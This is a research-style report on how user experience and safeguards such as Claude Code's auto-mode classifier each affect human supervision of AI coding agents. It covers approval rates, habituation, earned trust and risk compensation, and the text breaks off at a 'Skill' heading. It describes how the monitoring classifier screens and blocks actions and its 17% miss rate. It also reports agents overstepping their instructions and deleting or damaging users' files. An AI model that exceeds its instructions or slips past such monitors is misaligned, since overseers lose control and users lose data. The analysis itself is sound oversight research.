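# Separating the effect of user experience from the effect of safeguards on how people supervise AI agents

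## What is being measured, and why does user experience get in the way?

AI agents are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Users supervise them by approving or rejecting proposed actions, reviewing the results, interrupting work that is going wrong, and choosing how much the agent may do without asking. The companies that build agents add safeguards, which are features that stop or undo harmful actions. A safeguard may make users less careful. But users also change how they supervise as they gain experience, whether or not the product changes, so anyone measuring the effect of a safeguard has to remove the effect of experience.

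Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool actions agents took through its public programming interface. A developer might ask such an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, then pauses to show the developer a command it needs to run. This request for approval is called a permission prompt, and the developer can answer "yes", "no", or "yes, and don't ask again". Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found this kind of approval in 15. They note that one request to restructure a login module can produce dozens of prompts.

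Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a safeguard that takes over much of this work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Auto mode brings the human back in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, runs a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

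### Measures of supervision

The most common measure is the approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% for Claude Code, while an earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and Anthropic published the higher figure while arguing for fewer prompts. Users can also approve a prompt without reading it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was true of 61% of the developers who checked the agent's code carefully and 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

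The approval rate also depends on which prompts appear. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a user who picks "don't ask again" saves a rule, and the log records later matching actions as automatic decisions. For example, a developer who sees 100 prompts and rejects 3 has an approval rate of 97%. If she saves a rule that covers 60 routine commands, she sees 40 prompts and still rejects 3, so her approval rate drops to 92.5%. The lower rate makes her seem stricter, even though she now reviews fewer than half as many actions.

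A second measure, the share of sessions on auto-approve, captures part of what the approval rate misses. On auto-approve, the agent acts without asking first. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A safeguard like auto mode replaces prompts with a classifier, so switching it on raises the share of sessions without prompts even if every user is as careful as before. Researchers studying such a safeguard therefore need to count sessions with a classifier separately from sessions with no check at all.

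Time spent on a prompt is an unreliable measure of attention. Claude Code can log how long each action waited for a permission decision, but a long wait may mean that the user was reading closely or was away from the computer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of human reviewers who handled code contributions from AI agents, shows that time and effort can move in opposite directions. Between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Over the same records, comments per review fell by about a fifth between the reviewers' first contributions and their latest. Yu and colleagues think the extra hours were mostly time in the queue.

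The fourth measure is interruptions, when the user stops the agent in the middle of its work. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. So a count of interruptions includes both oversight and impatience. A low count is ambiguous too, since someone who approves every step beforehand has little need to interrupt.

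Some agents also write a plan and ask for approval before they start. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, but a developer can also reject a safe plan because she prefers another design.

None of these five measures captures every kind of supervision. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some set limits in advance, some followed the agent as it worked, and some reviewed the result afterwards. A developer who later reads every changed line in a separate program may leave no trace in the agent's log. The measures also don't show whether a user would catch a dangerous action, which can only be tested by planting one. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one prompt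 in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels protected by a safeguard. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives a stricter definition, in which one behavior must lower the objective probability of a bad event and cause a second behavior that raises it. For agents, the first behavior could be switching on a classifier and the second reading prompts less closely. A developer who skims prompts because the last thousand were harmless is not showing risk compensation, even if she has a classifier running, since the classifier did not cause the skimming.

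The definition doesn't specify how large the effect is. Under a separate hypothesis, risk homeostasis, people try to keep perceived risk at a preferred level and take more risk whenever it falls. Compensation can be much weaker than that, and in the mask study it was "at best partial".

The evidence for this idea is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman evaluated American car safety standards on the theory that drivers would respond to safer cars by driving more intensely, and concluded that the standards had brought no overall gain. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, points out that later work showed his results to be wrong. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on. We can't predict from these results how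 a classifier will affect people who use coding agents. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that developers may let an agent guess more often if its mistakes become easy to undo, but this prediction about incentives still needs to be tested.

The measurement matters because a safeguard's net benefit is what it catches minus what users stop catching. As an invented example, suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and a user working alone catches 60, so 40 get through. Now add a classifier that catches half of the 100, and assume its misses are unrelated to the user's. If the user stays as careful as before, 20 get through. If she catches only 20% of what reaches her, 40 get through, the same as without the classifier. If she stops checking, 50 get through, 10 more than without the classifier.

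In general, let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard catches, *c* the share the user catches without it, and *c′* the share she catches, with the safeguard in place, of those it misses. The safeguard helps as long as

(1 − *s*)(1 − *c′*) < 1 − *c*.

How much compensation can reduce safety therefore depends on how good the safeguard is and how careful the user was before. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, auto mode's classifier missed 17%. At that rate, a user who stopped checking entirely would still be safer with auto mode unless she had been catching more than 83% on her own. Anthropic similarly describes auto mode as a big improvement for people who were skipping permission checks and "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. The paid testers were much less careful than that second group. They caught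 13.6% of the planted commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. But they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and may have been less careful than developers on real projects.

Compensation can also spread beyond the protected setting. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, a review of epidemiological models, found that extra risk-taking only slightly affected the projected benefit if it was limited to circumcised men and their partners, but reduced it substantially if the whole adult population took more risks. Something similar could happen with agents, since 91% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed used at least two of them. Developers who get used to approving without reading in a tool with a classifier might do the same in a tool without one.

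### Tenure, cohort, period and exposure

We need four terms to describe when a change in supervision happened and whose supervision changed. For example, a developer called Maya starts using a coding agent on March 1. On June 1, the company launches a classifier that runs in the background for everyone, without changing the prompts or settings. An analyst looks at Maya's behavior on September 1.

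Her **cohort** is March, the month she joined, and it never changes. The **period** is September, the calendar date of the observation. Her **tenure**, how long she has used the agent, is 184 days. Her **exposure**, how long she has used it with the safeguard in place, is 92 days. For someone who joined in July, tenure and exposure would be equal, because that person has never used the agent without the safeguard.

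Tenure can be measured in days, but Anthropic counts sessions, and Yu and colleagues count reviews. The choice of unit can change the answer, because a daily user and an occasional one can have the same tenure in days but very different amounts of practice. Calendar units pose a further difficulty because any two of cohort, period and tenure determine the third.

### Why a plain before-and-after comparison fails

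The obvious way to look for risk compensation is to compare supervision before and after the launch. Say that Maya put 20% of her sessions on auto-approve in mid-May and 40% in September. The classifier may not explain the increase, because Maya also gained experience in between. She had used the agent for 75 days by mid-May and for more than twice as long by September. She may have learned which commands are harmless, or grown tired of the prompts, and might have reached 40% without the classifier.

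Averaging over all users doesn't remove the problem, and it adds another because the mix of new and experienced users also changes. In an invented example, new users use auto-approve in 20% of their sessions before the launch and experienced users in 40%, which are close to the rates Anthropic has measured in Claude Code. New users account for 70% of sessions at that point, so the average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26%.

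| Situation | New / experienced share of sessions | New users' rate | Experienced users' rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 70 / 30 | 20% | 40% | 26% |
| After, with a more experienced mix | 50 / 50 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| After, with fast growth | 80 / 20 | 20% | 40% | 24% |
| After, with fast growth and real compensation | 80 / 20 | 22% | 42% | 26% |

If sign-ups slow down and the mix moves to 50/50, the average rises to 30%. An analyst would report that the safeguard had made people less careful, although nobody at either level of experience had changed their behavior. If sign-ups speed up instead and the mix moves to 80/20, the average falls to 24%, and the analyst would report that people had become more careful.

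The last row is the worrying one because the average hides a real effect. The safeguard makes users less careful, and both groups auto-approve 2 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. But the influx of newcomers lowers the average by the same amount, so the dashboard shows 26% both before and after the launch. At these rates, every 10-point shift in the mix of new and experienced users moves the average by 2 points, so a few months of strong sales can hide a modest compensation effect.

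Shifts of that size do occur. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The median stretch of uninterrupted work by the agent had barely changed for months, which Anthropic attributed partly to a steady arrival of new users, who give the agent less latitude. When the very longest stretches became shorter after mid-January, Anthropic gave the larger and more varied user base as one explanation. If a safeguard had launched in those weeks, the "before" and "after" figures would have come from different populations.

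An analyst would like to know how the same users, with the same experience, would have supervised the agent in September without the classifier. Nobody can observe this, so every method estimates it from other users, other dates or an experiment.

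## How does supervision of agents change as users gain experience?

To estimate how Maya would have supervised her agent in September without the classifier, an analyst needs to know how supervision usually changes with experience. The evidence comes from usage logs, public records of code review, a test with planted commands, and surveys and interviews. Most of it suggests that people check individual actions less as they gain experience, but it is less clear whether they supervise less overall.

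### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how Claude Code users' behavior varied with the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The increase is only four percentage points, but it nearly doubles the rate. A news article, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, describes it as slight. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns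 to expertise* (2026), so a new user would interrupt about once in five sessions and an experienced user about once in three.

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users auto-approve more often because they actively monitor the agent instead of approving each action, not because they neglect supervision.

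We can work out what the numbers would have to look like if this were the whole explanation. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate on auto-approve and at another when they approve each action, and experience only changes how often they choose auto-approve. Suppose also that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Then users would have to interrupt 21% of turns on auto-approve and 1% of the others:

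The weighted average is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 for new users and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9 for experienced users.

That is a wide gap, and if the real one is narrower, experienced users must also interrupt more within the same kind of session, perhaps because they take on harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as a possibility. The averages also fit a more worrying pattern, in which experienced users interrupt 3% of turns on auto-approve and 13% of other turns, which again gives 9%. In that case, the sessions without approval prompts would also have the fewest interruptions. Interruption rates for each kind of session would show which pattern is right, but the article gives only the combined rate.

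Claude Code's design may explain part of the rise in auto-approval. It asked for approval by default at the time, so new users began with manual approval whether or not they wanted it. Anthropic notes that some of them may simply have changed the setting to suit their preferences.

The users at the two ends of the curve also differ. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the study 152 days later. Even someone who joined at the start needed almost five sessions a day to reach 750. The right end of the curve therefore describes unusually heavy users, while the left end includes people who tried the agent a few times and stopped. The heavy users may have auto-approved more than others from their first week. There are also fewer of them, so the estimates are less certain at high session counts, and Anthropic could not confirm whether the interruption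 rate was leveling off.

The amount of autonomy developers give their agents varies more between developers than between kinds of work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers about 11 kinds of work, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work accounted for 2%.

The work users gave the agent also changed during these months. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. So a user who had completed 10 sessions by October and 500 by February may also have been giving the agent different work, and writing a document calls for a different kind of supervision than repairing a database.

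Tenure is also different from expertise. In the same analysis, a novice's prompt led to about five agent actions, and an expert's led to about twelve. Claude rated expertise separately for each session, based on how precisely the user gave directions and what she asked the agent to verify. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. An accountant could count as an expert on her first day with the agent. A user may therefore delegate more because she knows her subject well, even if she hardly knows the agent.

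Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. This doesn't contradict the public curve, which rises, because the staff figures track change over calendar time and count interventions per session instead of per turn. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks also doubled over those months, so they probably had less to correct. An improving agent can therefore lower a measure of supervision without anyone becoming careless.

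### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point because they compared the same people early and late in their experience. They studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a person reviews before they become part of a project. The pull requests came from AI agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and went to public projects between January and July 2025. The researchers selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and had together written 11,429 reviews.

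When each reviewer's record is split into an early and a late half, the approval rate rises from 30.1% in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The rise is still 6.1 points when every reviewer counts equally, so a few very active reviewers do not explain it.

When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten steps of experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first step to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The 14.5-point rise in approval is larger than the 6.7-point difference between halves mostly because each half averages over earlier and later reviews. If approval rises steadily and the halves differ by 6.7 points, the first and last steps will differ by about 12.

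These rates are far below the 97% for permission prompts because reviewers can also comment without approving or asking for changes. They did so in about 61% of reviews in the first step and 52% in the last. The direction of change in these rates is therefore more informative than their level.

Comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, mostly among people who had become more approving. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

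Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less closely. They may be right, but approvals would also rise and comments fall if reviewers read every line and found fewer problems. The longer review times don't show which explanation is correct, since they probably reflect time spent waiting in the queue.

The main weakness is that Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. All four agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The median pull request stayed about the same size, so reviewers were not just getting smaller changes to check, but changes of the same size can contain fewer mistakes.

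If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they would have approved a larger share of pull requests from both agents and humans. To check this, the researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher.

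This comparison is limited because it goes by calendar month rather than by each reviewer's experience, and because the two groups of reviewers only partly overlap. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to allow a comparison within the same person. Either falling scrutiny or better agent code could cause a rise that affects only agents, so comparing against human pull requests cannot show which is responsible.

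Comparing the agents helps a little in telling whether the reviewers changed or the agents improved. Approval rose most clearly among Copilot's reviewers, by 9.1 points. The 3.8-point rise for Devin could be due to chance, and the changes for Codex and Cursor were smaller and based on few reviewers. But among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. Yu and colleagues think this fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one agent. It would also fit an improvement in all three, which is plausible because coding agents advanced quickly that year.

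Reviewing a pull request also differs from supervising an agent while it works. The reviewer sees finished code, can return to it later, and may never have given the agent an instruction. A developer answering a permission prompt has to judge a command before it runs, usually while doing something else.

### Attention within a single session

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers allows a comparison over a much shorter time, because the planted command appeared early in some sessions and late in others. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Approving the command did no harm, since only the text of the prompt had changed.

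The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier evaluated the same commands, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions went on. This makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize as dangerous, although people can be confused by commands that a classifier recognizes easily.

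The natural interpretation is that testers paid less attention as they saw more prompts. This fits research, cited by Salerno and colleagues, in which people paid less attention to security warnings they had seen repeatedly. But the size of the decline depends on two things that Anthropic doesn't report.

The comparison depends partly on how the company chose the position of the dangerous command. If it chose the position at random before each session, testers given an early position and those given a late one would have been alike on average. If the position depended on the task or on how the session was going, the two groups could have differed from the start.

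Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start than those who did not. Even with a random draw, a tester sees a late command only if she gets that far. People who approve quickly get through more prompts in the same time, while those who stop to investigate, or who reject a command and redirect the agent, may finish the session with fewer.

A change in which testers remain could by itself produce the drop Anthropic found, from 17% of dangerous commands caught early in a session to 5% at 50 prompts. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while 40% are hasty and catch 5%, and neither group changes during the session. Early on, the testers as a whole catch 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the catch rate there is 5%, even though nobody's attention has declined.

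Selection this extreme is unlikely, since some careful testers surely reached 50 prompts, so part of the decline is probably real. But the 5% is imprecise because it comes from a small part of the sample. If the refusal rate never exceeded 17% at any stage, the late group can have included at most about 28% of testers, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. That is roughly 300 people, of whom about 15 refused the command, and the group may have been much smaller.

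### What developers say about themselves

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 developers who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit such a change. The other two thirds may have stayed the same, become more careful, or become less careful without noticing. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed permissions straight away. About a fifth of the developers approved requests by default.

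However, about 77% of them said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. A developer may pay less attention to prompts on average while still reading prompts for actions that could do damage. An overall approval rate can't distinguish her from someone who has stopped reading them.

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 people, including 171 who used coding agents. Among these users, 68% agreed that they let AI tools do more of their work as they gained experience. An index of trust also correlated with an index of use (0.58).

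That correlation is weaker evidence about experience than it looks. The index of use weights how often people use agents twice as heavily as how long they have used AI tools, and the calculation includes 65 people who don't use agents. One of the four questions in the trust index is whether experience makes people delegate more. Causation could also run in either direction, since people who trust agents have more reason to use them. The sample came from personal networks and LinkedIn, and most respondents worked in Germany.

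The same survey suggests that delegation has limits. Ververs and colleagues found that 86% of agent users wanted the final decision on whether a change was ready to ship to rest entirely or mostly with a human. Most users also worried about relying too much on AI tools. Greater trust didn't remove this worry, which was about equally common among light and heavy users.

A survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for the idea that monitoring replaces approval. Respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Wu and colleagues surveyed people only once, so we can't tell whether these developers were stricter when they started.

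Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful when approving actions either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps people who delegate more also run into more problems.

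Some evidence suggests that users grow more cautious over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The share of respondents whose main concern was whether AI-written code would be easy to maintain rose from 3% to 19%. Their work also shifted from creating software toward reviewing, testing and debugging it. Some problems become visible only after months of use, and 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had similarly noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

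Most of the tools in Vella and Blincoe's study were assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, because agents were only beginning to spread at the time. By the second survey, 82% of the engineers used a different combination of tools, so their new concerns may have come from the new tools rather than from longer experience. Caution also didn't grow on every point, since the share who named code quality as their main concern fell from 44% to 36%.

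Developers in general also came to view AI tools less favorably. Vella and Blincoe cite the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 60% viewed the tools favorably in 2025, down from more than 70% in earlier years. Each survey reaches different people, so the decline doesn't show how anyone changed with experience. But it does show that attitudes can become more cautious over calendar time, even as users delegate more with growing tenure.

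The engineers who spend more of their effort on checking and the reviewers who write fewer comments may be the same kind of people. For example, a developer might review 10 changes a week and spend 10 minutes on each. If a year later her agents produce 30 changes a week and she spends 5 minutes on each, her weekly reviewing time has risen from 100 to 150 minutes. She would truthfully report more checking, even though she now spends half as long on each change.

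### Changes over months and changes within a session

The usage logs, the review records and the developers' own accounts have different weaknesses, but all three suggest that people check individual actions or changes less as they gain experience. The evidence on whether something else makes up for the reduced checking is much weaker. Experienced users interrupt their agents more often, and many developers say they watch their agents, which suggests that something might. But the studies that cover months didn't plant dangerous actions, and the test that did covers a single session.

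| Study | Unit of experience | Longest span | Whom it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage data | Sessions | About 5 months | Newer and more experienced users |
| Yu and colleagues | Reviews | About 6 months | The same reviewers, early and late |
| Anthropic, planted commands | Prompts | One session | Testers who saw the command early and late |
| Vella and Blincoe | Calendar time | 6 months | The same engineers, surveyed twice |

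The fall from 17% to 5% does not show that the decline continues for months, because attention that fades during an afternoon may return the next morning. In that case, a user with a year's experience could start each day as alert as a newcomer. If attention recovers only partly, small losses could add up across sessions. Testing which of these happens would require planting commands at the same point in a session for users with different amounts of experience.

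Changes within a session and changes over months of use can also be confused with each other. Suppose Maya catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that, and her rate returns to 17% at the start of each new session. In the spring her sessions have 50 prompts, so she catches 17%. By the autumn she gives the agent longer tasks, her sessions have 100 prompts, and her average is (17 + 5) / 2 = 11%. An analyst who looked only at tenure would conclude that months of use had made her less careful, even though she was as alert as before at any given point in a session.

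A safeguard that removes prompts would have the opposite effect. If a classifier handled half of Maya's prompts, her sessions would return to 50 prompts and her average catch rate to 17%. That gain could hide risk compensation, because she might read each prompt less closely than she otherwise would and still catch more than 11%. To detect this, the analyst would have to compare users with the same tenure on prompts at the same point in a session.

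## Do experienced users check less out of habit, earned trust or changed settings?

Experienced users check individual actions less, and how they react to a new safeguard depends on why. Suppose by September Maya answers most prompts at a glance. She may have stopped noticing their content, which is habituation. She may have concluded from months of harmless prompts that the agent rarely does damage, which is earned trust. She may have learned to catch problems by watching the agent and interrupting it, which is a skill. Or she may have saved settings that let many commands run without a prompt, so her approval rate now covers a different set of actions. Several of these can be true at once.

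### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response caused by repeating a stimulus. The 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. Researchers can tell habituation from tiredness by changing the stimulus, because a tired person would respond weakly to the new one too. In *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, adults' brain responses to a repeated tone weakened, then rose when the pitch changed.

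A habituated response recovers at least partly during a break, but according to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, it weakens faster or further after several rounds of repetition and recovery. It also weakens faster when repetition is more frequent. If Maya has habituated to permission prompts, she should read them more closely on the morning after a holiday, lose that attention sooner than she did in her first week, and still notice a prompt that looks different. She might also read more closely in an unfamiliar project, since Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe evidence that habituation can be specific to the context where it develops.

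The closest evidence comes from computer security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments that each followed a group of people over days or weeks. In one, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times and rated how severe they were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed color, gained a symbol or moved. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to separate habituation from general tiredness.

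People's eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, so for security warnings, at least, small losses add up over a week.

The other experiment measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. The students saw about five warnings a day, and at the start they rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always had the same design and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

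Breaks from the warnings helped here too. After a day or more without them, the odds that a student would reject a dangerous app were about twice as high as the model otherwise predicted, although this estimate is imprecise.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge. This can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the designs, because the researchers assigned students at random and installations were harmless in both groups. But it could explain why students who saw changing warnings also became less careful, by 11 points.

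Habituation also differs from habit, as Vance and colleagues explain in an appendix. A developer with a habit presses "yes" automatically because doing so has always let the work continue, while one who has habituated gives the prompt less attention without being aware of it. The agent's log looks the same in both cases.

### Evidence from clinical alerts

Studies of medical software give less consistent results. Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) studied alerts that prompt clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Clinicians responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and about 35% after 36 weeks.

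In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for a similar decline among 112 primary care clinicians and didn't find one. They tracked six new reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, for at least six months each. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

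The number of reminders and how often they repeated mattered more. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians struggle to pick out useful alerts among many useless ones, and that the passage of time matters less.

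The decline may also be missing because these clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, had habituated to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. The new reminders came in a familiar box, so they may not have seemed new. The figures on volume and repetition also compare different clinicians, so they don't prove that removing reminders would make any given clinician more attentive.

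### How habituation can hide risk compensation

If habituation were the only cause, adding a classifier that runs in the background and leaves the prompts alone would not change how quickly users become less attentive. A classifier that removes most prompts would give users a rest from them, so they should read the remaining ones more closely.

A launch that also changes the prompt design is harder to interpret. Suppose Maya catches 50% of dangerous commands before a launch. The classifier makes her less careful and lowers this by 10 points, but a redesigned prompt draws her attention and raises it by 10 points. An analyst sees 50% before and after, and reports no risk compensation. When the new prompt's novelty wears off, Maya's rate falls to 40%, and the analyst attributes the drop to growing experience.

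The novelty of a redesigned prompt may not last long. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. The warnings in the app store experiment worked for three weeks, but their appearance changed each time, whereas a company usually redesigns a prompt once.

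### Earned trust

A user can also check less because she has good evidence that the agent is safe. Suppose Maya starts out believing that 1 in 20 prompts is harmful, as if she had already seen 20 prompts and one of them had been bad. After *n* harmless prompts in a row, her estimate is 1/(20 + *n*). Reviewing a prompt takes 10 seconds and always reveals a harmful action, while a harmful action that she approves costs her 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, to repair. Reviewing is worthwhile as long as

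1,800 / (20 + *n*) > 10,

so it stops paying at *n* = 160. Now add a safeguard that stops 80% of the harmful actions she approves. The expected loss from a harmful prompt falls to 360 seconds, and reviewing stops paying at *n* = 16.

| Harmless prompts so far | Estimated chance of harm | Expected loss from skipping a review, without / with safeguard | Maya's best choice, without / with safeguard |
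|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 72 / 14 seconds | Review / review |
| 50 | 1.4% | 26 / 5 seconds | Review / skip |
| 300 | 0.3% | 6 / 1 seconds | Skip / skip |

The safeguard therefore has no effect on Maya's checking at prompt 5, a large effect at prompt 50 and none at prompt 300. Very experienced users had stopped checking before the safeguard launched, so an analyst who studied only them could wrongly conclude that it causes no risk compensation.

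The point at which the effect appears also depends on how much damage an action can do. In general, reviewing stops paying at

*n* = (1 − *s*)*h*/*r* − 20,

where *s* is the share of harm the safeguard stops, *h* is the cost of a harmful action and *r* is the cost of a review. For actions that could cost Maya 10 hours, the same starting belief gives 3,580 prompts without the safeguard and 700 with it. If she sees 40 such prompts a day, the safeguard would change her behavior between about day 18 and day 90. For actions that cost half an hour, at the same pace, the effect would be over by day 4. An average over all prompts mixes the two.

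Real users won't switch abruptly from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing. Ancker and colleagues mention another pattern, probability matching, in which people respond to an alert about as often as responding is useful. If Maya behaved this way, the safeguard would cut her reviews by 80% at every stage, with the largest absolute drop at the start, when she reviews most. The two models give different predictions for new users, but both predict that the safeguard has little effect on users who have seen hundreds of harmless prompts.

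Some survey evidence fits this explanation. Of the developers who answered permission questions for Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times, and 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards limited risky actions. The second finding resembles risk compensation, but these are self-reports, and the survey did not measure how much less people check.

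The calculation also weakens an argument for habituation, because inspection takes time and reviewers with good reason to expect fewer mistakes should spend less time on it. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly, whereas the reviewers they studied also commented less. They accept that some of the reduction may be rational, but how much can't be determined from their comment counts.

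Trust can also be mistaken, because users don't always find out about harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among reports that showed what the user knew, 83% of users noticed the damage immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people rarely report damage they haven't seen. So Maya may be counting some harmful prompts as harmless.

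Half an hour also underestimates the damage in the worst cases. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could judge the chances of recovery, the loss was permanent. These are unusually bad incidents, but a user who estimates the damage from everyday mistakes will stop checking too early.

If experienced users check less because the agent has earned their trust, they will respond to a safeguard only if they know about it or notice its effects. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which uses auto mode, the classifier blocks an action in about 10% of sessions. Some users may take these blocks as proof that the classifier protects them. Others may become more careful because they see that the agent attempts more dangerous things than they had realized.

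### Skill

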